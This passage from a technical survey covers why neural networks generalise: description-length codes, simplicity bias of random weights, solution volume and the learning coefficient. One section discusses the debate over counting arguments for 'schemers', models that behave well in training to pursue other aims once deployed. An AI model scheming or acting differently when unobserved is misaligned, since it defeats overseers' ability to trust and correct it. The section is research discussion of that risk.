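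Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to give the regret a firmer justification by proving that, under a condition, the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. For deterministic training, this description length comes from a code that gives short codewords to the weights that training produces most often when the inputs are fixed and the labels are drawn from their true distribution.

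The condition requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew the inputs and the final weights could. In the example, the network gives the full set of labels a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so that person must still have at least 20 bits of uncertainty about which labels produced the weights. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when many sets of labels lead to the same weights, and to fail when a network memorises or fits badly, but they can't check it directly. It looks hard to meet for a network with millions of precise weights, since changing one label will usually change some of them.

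The description length in the theorem is also odd, because it can be almost zero however much the network has learned. If training has no randomness, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so once we know the inputs, the weights can't be more uncertain than the labels. For clearly labelled photographs, the uncertainty in the labels is almost zero, and so is the description length.

Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on test errors for a network with m training examples and n test examples. The limit includes the number of bits needed to state which examples were in the training set, and this term makes it uninformative. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. If the examples are split at random, the chance that all n mistakes land in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem excludes only outcomes less likely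 than a threshold, which is always smaller than this chance. So it can't rule out this network, no matter how small the regret is.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size and amount of weight decay. Among the networks that fitted the training data well, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training and test data. The correlation was the same whether they measured performance by loss or by error rate, while the best earlier measure in their comparison reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error rate. Correlations were also 0.9 or higher for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A description length can't be negative, but three of these 99 networks had a negative regret. All three had fitted the training data very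 badly.

Some of this correlation follows from how the prequential length is defined. Each block is new to the network when the sender encodes it, so the prequential length is a sum of losses on unseen data. Subtracting the final training loss gives the regret, which is much like the generalisation gap except that it averages over smaller training sets. The regret is still useful because it needs no separate test set, but its high correlation with the gap is weak evidence that description length causes generalisation.

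### Excess description length

A network can also store facts about its training examples that are no help with new ones, and the regret counts these too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove them by subtracting the final network's loss on new data instead of its training loss:

EDL = prequential length − n × (test loss per label)

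where n is now the number of training labels. If the final network in the example needs 0.08 bits for each new label, the excess description length (EDL) is 500 − 80 = 420 bits. The other 60 bits of the regret are information that helps only with the training labels.

The two measures differ most on random labels. A network that memorises 1,000 random yes-or-no labels has a prequential length of about 1,000 bits and a final training loss near zero, so its regret is about 1,000 bits. If its predictions for new examples stay at chance, its loss on them is still 1 bit each, and the EDL is about zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL is at least zero if no training step, on average, makes predictions on new data worse. Training for too long can break this condition, and the EDL may then be negative.

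They designed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The first kind may need only a few examples, because a single label can rule out many possibilities. If eight rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input, seeing "yes" identifies the rule and removes 3 bits of uncertainty, even though the label has only two possible values.

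An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. We usually don't know that loss, but we can calculate the EDL from training logs and a test set. However, the test set has to come from the same source as the training data, so we can't tell from a high EDL whether the network has learned a procedure that works on data from other sources.

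### A code for the network alone

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a valid code for a trained network without its data. The code works for networks that can generate examples, such as language models. The sender trains a teacher network on real data, and both sides hold copies of a student network. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate examples from a shared random seed. The sender picks one so that the choices follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only that example's number. Both sides then train their copies of the student on the example.

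Each message takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead, so its length depends mainly on how much the two networks disagree. The receiver never needs the real data, and unpredictable details in the data add almost nothing to the length. For networks with 100 million weights trained on text and images, the code length per token (a word, character or other small unit of data) was 10 to 100 times shorter than with the prequential code. Finzi and colleagues found that the regret is typically several times larger than this more rigorous measure, but that datasets tend to rank similarly on both.

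Qiu and colleagues found that, among networks trained to the same loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions under this code, a result that counting weights would hide. They caution that decoding a larger network takes more computation, which may explain part of the difference. The code describes the student, not the teacher, and its length never falls during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned.

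A valid code leads to a guarantee about new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a network with an L-bit description satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where n is the number of independent training examples. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, a description of 4,000 bits limits the gap to about 15 percentage points. A description of 2.4 million bits gives a limit of about 370 points, which is useless. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to distributions over weights. They use KL(Q‖P), the same weight cost as in the variational code, and require us to fix the prior before seeing the training labels.

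Qiu and colleagues used a related bound for language models to obtain the strongest guarantees so far for networks with around a billion weights. The bound became tighter as the network and its training data grew together. Like the guarantee for short rules in the first section, it covers only new data from the same source as the training data.

### Universal codes for Transformers

All these codes depend on a choice of prior or training procedure. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether some code for the weights could be at least as good as any other, as Kolmogorov complexity is for programs. They study the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers.

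They call a two-part code universal if, for any other two-part code, there is a constant c such that

L_universal(D) ≤ L_other(D) + c

for every dataset D. This is what "optimal up to a constant" means. As in the invariance theorem, the constant does not depend on the data.

Only a machine with unlimited time and memory can meet this definition exactly, so Shaw and colleagues construct a series of increasingly large Transformers that approaches it. In each Transformer, most of the weights act as an interpreter for a simple general-purpose computer, whose program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input. More layers let the program run longer, and more tokens give it more memory. The prior assigns a probability of 2⁻ᶻ to weights that encode a program of z bits, so describing the network takes as many bits as describing the program.

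Such a prior is too rigid for ordinary training, so they also prove that a variational code can have the same property. Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians, which gradient descent can work with directly. All layers share one set of weights, because otherwise the description would grow with the number of layers even if the program stayed the same. Weights in the unused part of the program's memory keep their prior distribution, so they add nothing to the description length.

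For any real network, though, the guarantee is weak. If c is 100,000 bits, it amounts to a negligible 0.0001 bits per label over a billion labels. But a plain list of the 1,000 labels in the earlier example takes only 1,000 bits, so a guarantee of coming within 100,000 bits of the best code is useless there. A finite Transformer also has too few layers and too little memory to run most programs.

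Another gap is that the theorem limits the description length only of weights that imitate the general-purpose computer. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that this imitation can be a very inefficient use of a Transformer, and gradient descent will rarely produce such weights. Two codes could therefore both satisfy the theorem and still rank the simplicity of two ordinary trained networks differently.

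The guarantee applies to the shortest description that exists, but training may not find it. Shaw and colleagues discovered this when they trained Transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

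## Why random weights favour simple functions

If we choose a network's weights at random, a few functions turn up far more often than the rest, and they tend to be simple. This happens before training and without any penalty on long descriptions. It is the main link between maximum entropy and MDL. Under maximum entropy, we use a prior that treats weight settings evenly, and such a prior can give functions roughly the probabilities they would have under MDL.

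The link depends on the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the chance that a network with random weights computes it, so a function has a high probability if the settings that produce it fill a large share of weight space. Such a function also has a short description under the variational code from the last section.

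The Solomonoff prior favours short programs because a longer program needs more random coin tosses to come out right. Similarly, a simple function may put few conditions on a network's weights, which can otherwise vary freely.

### A proof for the perceptron

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) worked out part of this prior exactly for the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has three input bits, and that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the probability of the weights unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian centred on zero. The number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. It can't be 8, because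 the input 000 always gives a sum of zero.

To see why, suppose the weights have sizes 1, 2 and 4 and their signs are then chosen at random. Let N be the total size of the negative weights. The perceptron's lowest possible sum is −N, which it produces when the input has a 1 at each negative weight and a 0 elsewhere. Changing any bit of that input raises the sum by the size of the bit's weight, so the sum is positive exactly when the sizes for the changed bits total more than N. The eight possible sets of changes have totals of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, so 7 − N inputs give a positive sum. The eight sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different N, so the number of inputs with a positive sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. The same argument works for other sizes, provided no two sets of weights have the same total size.

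| Inputs with output 1 | Functions with this count | Functions the perceptron can compute | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 28 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 3 | 56 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 4 | 70 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 5 | 56 | 6 | 1/48 |
| 6 | 28 | 3 | 1/24 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 |

The function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/8, because it only requires all three weights to be negative. If every function were equally likely, its probability would be 1/256. To output 1 only for the input 100, the perceptron needs a positive first weight, two negative ones, and a first weight smaller in size than either of the others. The extra condition cuts the probability to 1/24. Mingard and colleagues suggest that complex functions generally put more conditions on the weights, and so fill less of the weight space.

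Rule A from the first section, "at least one bit is 1", also has a probability of 1/8. Rule B, "an odd number of bits are 1", has a probability of zero because it isn't one of the 32 functions this perceptron can compute. Some of the perceptron's bias therefore comes from being unable to compute certain functions. A network with a hidden layer of four units and constant terms can compute all 256 functions, so its bias has to come from how much of the parameter space each function fills.

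The "entropy" in the paper's title is the entropy of a single function's outputs, whereas the maximum entropy principle concerns the entropy of the prior. Output entropy is 0 bits for a function that always gives the same answer and 1 bit for a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. Functions with low entropy are simple, since we can describe them by giving the usual output and listing a few exceptions. But "copy the first bit" is also simple, and its entropy is 1 bit. When Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons with seven input bits, the seven functions that copy one bit were the most probable of those that output 1 for exactly half the inputs, so there is some bias towards simplicity beyond the bias towards low entropy.

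They also proved that adding a layer of ReLU units to an infinitely wide network without constant terms lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. With enough layers, almost every random network computes a simple but useless function that gives the same answer for every input.

### A limit on the probability of complex functions

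A more general argument applies to any network that we can describe briefly. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can calculate P(f) for every function, and can then build a code in which f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. This code gives a description of f, so the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can't be much greater than −log₂ P(f). Rearranging gives

P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f))

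where the constant c covers the description of the network and the code. If one function is 10 bits more complex than another, its maximum probability is about 1,000 times lower.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so experimenters replace it with a computable substitute K̃(f) and test whether P(f) stays below about 2^(−aK̃(f) − b), where a and b depend on the network. This bound has worked well for small networks, but nobody has fully explained why.

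The limit is one-sided, so a simple function may still be very improbable, as rule B is for the perceptron. An even prior over functions also satisfies the limit, because a function's shortest description is never much longer than a list of its outputs. Mingard and colleagues point out that the argument shows only that any strong bias must be towards simplicity, not that networks are biased. As with the invariance theorem, the constant makes the result less useful for small functions.

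### From random weights to trained networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested a ten-layer network that can compute every function from seven bits to one. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, because each assigns a 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible inputs. The researchers estimated a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when the string keeps repeating earlier patterns. They then drew 100 million random weight settings and recorded which functions the network computed.

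The network's hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function, because it allowed the strength of the bias to be varied. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, P(f) fell steeply with complexity. Larger weights put the network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and P(f) then fell less steeply.

The exact steepness matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The network with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so a complexity of 100 bits is about 1,000 times as likely as a complexity near zero. With a standard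 deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, yet most random networks computed complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues next trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training label right. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those labels, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. On simple targets, the network with small weights made clearly fewer errors on new inputs than the chaotic one. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic network learned more complex ones. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

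They also tried discarding every solution above a chosen complexity. This helped a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, but its errors rose steadily as they raised the limit. The network with small weights did about equally well with any limit above the target's complexity, because it rarely found complex solutions.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether they could predict what training finds from random weights alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, it has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the chance that a random network has that complexity. The resulting predictions closely resembled the complexities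 of the trained networks for several targets and training set sizes.

This is better evidence than the difference in errors, because larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, and the chaotic network might have done worse for reasons unrelated to its prior. The prediction involves no training and still gave the right pattern for both networks. But it concerns only levels of complexity, and two functions of equal complexity can give very different answers. The next section takes up the harder question of whether training finds individual functions in proportion to the space they fill.

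Similar networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also made more errors with larger weights or more layers. Mingard and colleagues couldn't repeat the full calculation for images, so this trend is only consistent with their explanation. They present simplicity bias as a reason large networks generalise at all, and suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that the optimiser introduces.

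### How architecture changes the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) show that simplicity bias isn't a property of neural networks in general. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. Their measures were Lempel–Ziv compression, frequency (which is high when the output changes rapidly as the input changes), and the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce the pattern.

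ReLU networks with random weights almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units computed much more complex functions as they got deeper or their weights got larger. This is partly because doubling the input to a ReLU unit just doubles its output, whereas doubling the input to a tanh unit makes its S-curve steeper.

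| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer | Lower, and removes the effect of weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher |

Transformers use several of these components, and with random weights they also produced simple sequences. Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias toward any frequency by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even after training.

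They also changed the bias by choosing different units and weight sizes. This could help networks learn complex functions such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, or make them less likely to learn shortcuts. The designer can therefore choose a bias to suit the problem, but has to know something about it first.

The bias can also depend on how the inputs are encoded. If a perceptron's input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs give opposite sums, so it outputs 1 for exactly half of the inputs. The probability of the function that always outputs 0 then falls from 1/8 to zero. Mingard and colleagues (2019) found that adding layers soon restores the usual bias, and they regard this case as an exception.

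A bigger concern for reasoning is that these measures can rate a function as complex even when a short program computes it. Modular arithmetic and rule B have very short programs, but their outputs change whenever the input changes slightly, so they have high frequencies. A network that favours low frequencies will tend to avoid them. Lempel–Ziv compression has a similar weakness, because it exploits only repeated patterns. It can't compress the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. Its score for a function also depends on the order in which we list the inputs. The three measures agreed closely on Teney and colleagues' random networks, but that tells us little about the unusual functions on which program length and frequency disagree, which may include many reasoning procedures.

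### Counting functions or counting weights

The difference between an even prior over functions and an even prior over weights also matters in a dispute about what future AI systems will want. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. On this argument, a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, and we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, which is that we should take scheming seriously if there are many ways a model could become a schemer.

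Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong on nearly all the other problems. The network still gave correct answers to new problems. Networks can compute the bad functions too, since other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

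In the discussion that followed the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. A huge number of programs can compute the same function. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores any bits it doesn't need. If the rule for addition takes 50 bits, the other 950 can be anything, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs follow the rule. If a table of the training answers takes 500 bits, at most 2⁵⁰⁰ programs contain it, including all the different ways to answer new problems. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation, and the failure of a count over functions is not evidence against a count over programs.

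Hubinger is right to distinguish counting functions from counting weights, and the experiments with random weights support the distinction. A uniform prior over functions predicts that learning is impossible, whereas a uniform prior over weights came close to predicting what small networks learn. But this doesn't show that schemers fill more of weight space than other models. One critic pointed out that Hubinger had earlier described perfectly aligned models as essentially one of a kind, which makes sense only as a count of functions. Hubinger answered that this was a simplification for a talk.

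Belrose and Pope's side also argued that programs are a poor model of networks, because training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed size and running time and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Belrose would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions was related to Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger replied that programs were only a convenient way to show the mistake, and that the reasoning also works for algorithms of fixed size. The results from 2025 can't settle this disagreement, because Lempel–Ziv complexity is too crude a substitute for program length.

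A related argument is that schemers are likely because their goals can be very simple. Some readers saw this as another form of the counting argument, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free. Belrose and Pope reply that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer in training. This is reasonable, but the evidence for that bias comes mostly from much simpler functions, and large language models already respond very differently to small changes in wording.

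*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, treating counts as weak evidence that becomes weaker the less they resemble the way training selects a model. In the discussion, its author draws an analogy with evolution, which produced many clever animals with legs even though very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. One reader replied that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable way of measuring the possibilities. The author answered that this was itself just a counting argument, applied to ways of measuring.

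Hubinger and the essay's defenders agreed that counting the possible settings of a network's weights would be legitimate, but that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to do it. Even an exact count would help us predict a model's goals only if gradient descent finds each kind of solution about as often as random sampling would.

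## Whether solution volume explains what gradient descent finds

According to the volume hypothesis, weight settings that generalise take up most of the volume of those that fit the training data. If so, gradient descent needs no bias of its own, because almost any method that reaches a perfect fit will probably find a solution that generalises. The rival view is that training itself supplies the bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the research behind this view, including the result that gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin boundary.

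Both sides accept that bad solutions exist, but they disagree about how much of parameter space these solutions fill and why gradient descent avoids them. A learner that picks at random among the parameter settings that fit the training data has the prior described in the last section, which is biased towards simple functions. If gradient descent finds each kind of solution about as often as this learner does, it has the same bias.

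### Guess-and-check

The most direct test is to train without gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random between −1 and 1 until the network gets every training label right. They applied it to LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, which was trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs from between 2 and 32 training images. Its accuracy on new images was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Fitting the training images does not guarantee this accuracy, since the same network can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong.

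The training sets were tiny because guessing takes too many tries on larger ones. A random function has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of fitting n yes-or-no labels, which is about 1 in 4 billion for 32 labels.

Chiang and colleagues also limited the comparison to networks with similar losses. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number can push its loss towards zero without changing its answers, so they rescaled each layer to a standard size before measuring the loss. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do "much much better" if the networks were not matched by loss, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses. This considerably weakens the comparison as evidence for the volume hypothesis, which is about the typical setting of the weights that fits the data.

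*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a second problem. Starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1 makes the network's outputs very large, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every label is right. The gradients then become tiny and training nearly stops, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the training images. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and compared them with 2,000 found by guessing.

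| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, starting from weights scaled to the size of each layer | 96.3% |

The scaled start is standard practice and makes no difference to guess-and-check, because the size of a layer's weights doesn't affect the network's answers. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guess-and-check networks that already fitted the data perfectly, SGD improved almost all of them. They conclude that the solutions that generalise best fill only a small part of the space of perfect fits.

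Still, the guessed networks did far better than chance (50%). On this task, choosing at random among perfect fits accounts for about 70% of SGD's advantage over chance, and the optimiser adds the rest.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks, using up to 32 training images. Wider networks were more accurate when trained by SGD but not when found by guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers consistently lowered the accuracy of the guessed networks and either lowered that of the trained ones or made little difference, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

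### Measuring volume with the Wang–Landau method

Guess-and-check can't reach larger training sets, but physicists have a way to estimate the volume of regions too rare to find by guessing. The Wang–Landau method sorts all possible weight settings into cells according to their accuracy on the training and test data. It then estimates how many settings each cell contains. It works as follows:

1. Give every cell the same estimate, g = 1, and choose a multiplier f, usually e ≈ 2.718.
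2. Start from some setting of the weights, change a few weights at random, and find which cell the new setting belongs to.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old cell) / g(new cell), or always if this ratio is above 1. After a rejection, keep the old setting.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current cell by f, and add one to its count of visits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the walk has visited all the cells about equally often. Then replace f by its square root, reset the counts, and continue until f is almost exactly 1.

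Suppose one cell contains 999 settings and another contains one. A plain random walk would visit the first cell 999 times as often. In this walk, each visit to a cell raises the estimate of that cell's size, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. The two cells get equal numbers of visits only once the ratio of their estimates is about 999 to 1, which is the ratio we wanted to find.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied this method to a toy problem. The network had to predict the colour of dots on two interlocking spirals after training on 40 of them. Zhang defined the entropy of a region as the logarithm of its volume, and calculated the average test accuracy of all weight settings with a given training loss. This average was between 83% and 87% for networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. Networks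 of the same size trained to the same loss with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, reached 71% to 78%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Yangs cited earlier) extended the comparison to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They combined Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as the positions of moving particles and calculates the forces on them from the gradient of the loss. The weight settings that filled the most volume at a low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained in the usual way. They call this the high-entropy advantage. It was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

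### Does the size of the training set explain the conflict?

Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions are worse than trained ones, while Yang and colleagues found that they are usually better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the results differ because of the amount of training data. They tested this on networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282, and a wider one 151,862. Each learned to sort MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing photographs into ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 training images.

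The largest of these calculations took 645 hours and ran several walks in parallel, each with nearly a billion steps. Every cell in the comparison contains only networks that got all the training labels right. Pakman and colleagues used the test accuracy of the fullest cell as the result of random selection, because the counts fall very quickly on either side of it. Each table entry gives the percentage accuracy for random selection, then for gradient descent using all the training images at each step, then for SGD.

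| Training images | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
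| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Training beat random selection by 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow.

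This only partly reconciles the earlier results. All twelve gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 images, but four widened slightly between 300 and 600. Some narrowing is also inevitable as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full gradient descent after 30 images and 2.2 times as many after 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

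A bigger problem is that random selection never won in these experiments, even with 600 images, whereas typical settings beat trained networks in Zhang's spiral problem with only 40 training dots. So something besides the amount of data must differ. It may be width, since Zhang's networks had at most eight units per layer, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD does worse in narrow networks while guess-and-check does about equally well at any width. The measure of fit may matter too. Zhang compared networks with the same training loss, while Pakman and colleagues compared networks with perfect training accuracy, many of which may get some labels right by only a small margin.

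Pakman and colleagues also criticise the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training data, so whether generalising solutions fill most of the space can't depend on the network alone. They regard simplicity bias as the more basic fact, which gives good solutions large volumes when the target is simple.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network with w units in each of d layers explains the data, and we choose at random among all the settings of a larger network, with W units in each of D layers, that fit n training examples. With high probability, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

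wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The proof hides the small network inside the large one. In a layer of 1,000 units, preserving a 10-unit network mainly restricts the 10 × 1,000 weights that lead into those units, and the other 990,000 can vary freely. One small solution therefore accounts for a huge volume of large ones. Exact copies would have no volume at all when weights are continuous, so Madhow and Wang also show how far each restricted weight can move without spoiling the predictions.

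The theorem shows that random selection can generalise without help from an optimiser, but it needs a lot of data. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is already 300,000. If a fraction ε of the training labels is wrong and the network has to fit them, the limit becomes roughly Wε, which is uninformative for a network 1,000 units wide unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

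Gan and Isola (2026) found that random changes to the weights of large pretrained models often improve performance on a particular task, but rarely do so for small models. This shows that good solutions can be dense near a trained network. But gradient descent had already found that region, so we can't infer from this result whether random selection could replace the original training.

### A test of robustness

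High-entropy networks may have advantages that test accuracy doesn't measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small Transformers that had learned addition modulo 67. Each had about 215,000 weights, had trained on 2,244 of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers, and got every remaining pair right. One came from AdamW, a form of gradient descent with weight decay. The other came from Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which selected it from the region with the most volume at its training loss. The overall size of the weights was the same in both.

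The researchers then added 500 examples written in new symbols and trained both networks with AdamW until they had memorised both these and the original training pairs. The table shows each network's accuracy on the original test pairs after this training, averaged over ten runs.

| Added examples | AdamW network | High-entropy network |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
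| x + y modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

The AdamW network had lost part of its general rule, although both networks still got the original training pairs right. Two networks with perfect test accuracy can therefore differ in how easily they lose the rule.

The cause is less clear. For each kind of network, all ten runs started from the same trained copy, so chance differences between the two copies could have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues point to effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. The matrix that computes the attention layer's queries had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the high-entropy one. They interpret the higher number as a richer set of features that protects what the network has learned. But a 128-by-128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103, so much of the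 high-entropy matrix could be random values that the task doesn't constrain. That would also fit the solution's large volume, and it would leave room to store new examples without disturbing the rule.

### The learning coefficient

The experiments so far compare volumes across the whole space, whereas Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory concerns the volume around a particular solution. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls. For small ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

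For a single weight w whose loss is w², the acceptable settings lie between −√ε and √ε. Their volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.

| Loss near the minimum | λ |
|---|---|
| w₁² | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 |
| w₁², with a second weight that has no effect | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 |

In ordinary statistical models, any change to the parameters changes the output, so λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many changes to the weights have little or no effect on the output, so λ can be much smaller.

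The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps every weight setting and weights each one by its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the local minimum contributes little. The volume that matters is therefore proportional to (1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm of the region's total weight gives its free energy, which is approximately

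nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy. The first term is the cost of encoding the data and the second is the cost of describing the weights, as in a two-part code.

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, with λ = 10 for the first and λ = 50 for the second. With n = 10,000, the first has an advantage of 40 × ln 10,000 ≈ 368 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), so the learner assigns the first region about 10¹⁶⁰ times the probability of the second. Given enough data, the preference can reverse if the second solution fits a little better. If its loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example, it gains 100 nats over 10,000 examples, which is less than the 368 it needs. Over 100,000 examples it gains 1,000 nats against a penalty of about 461, so the second region becomes more probable.

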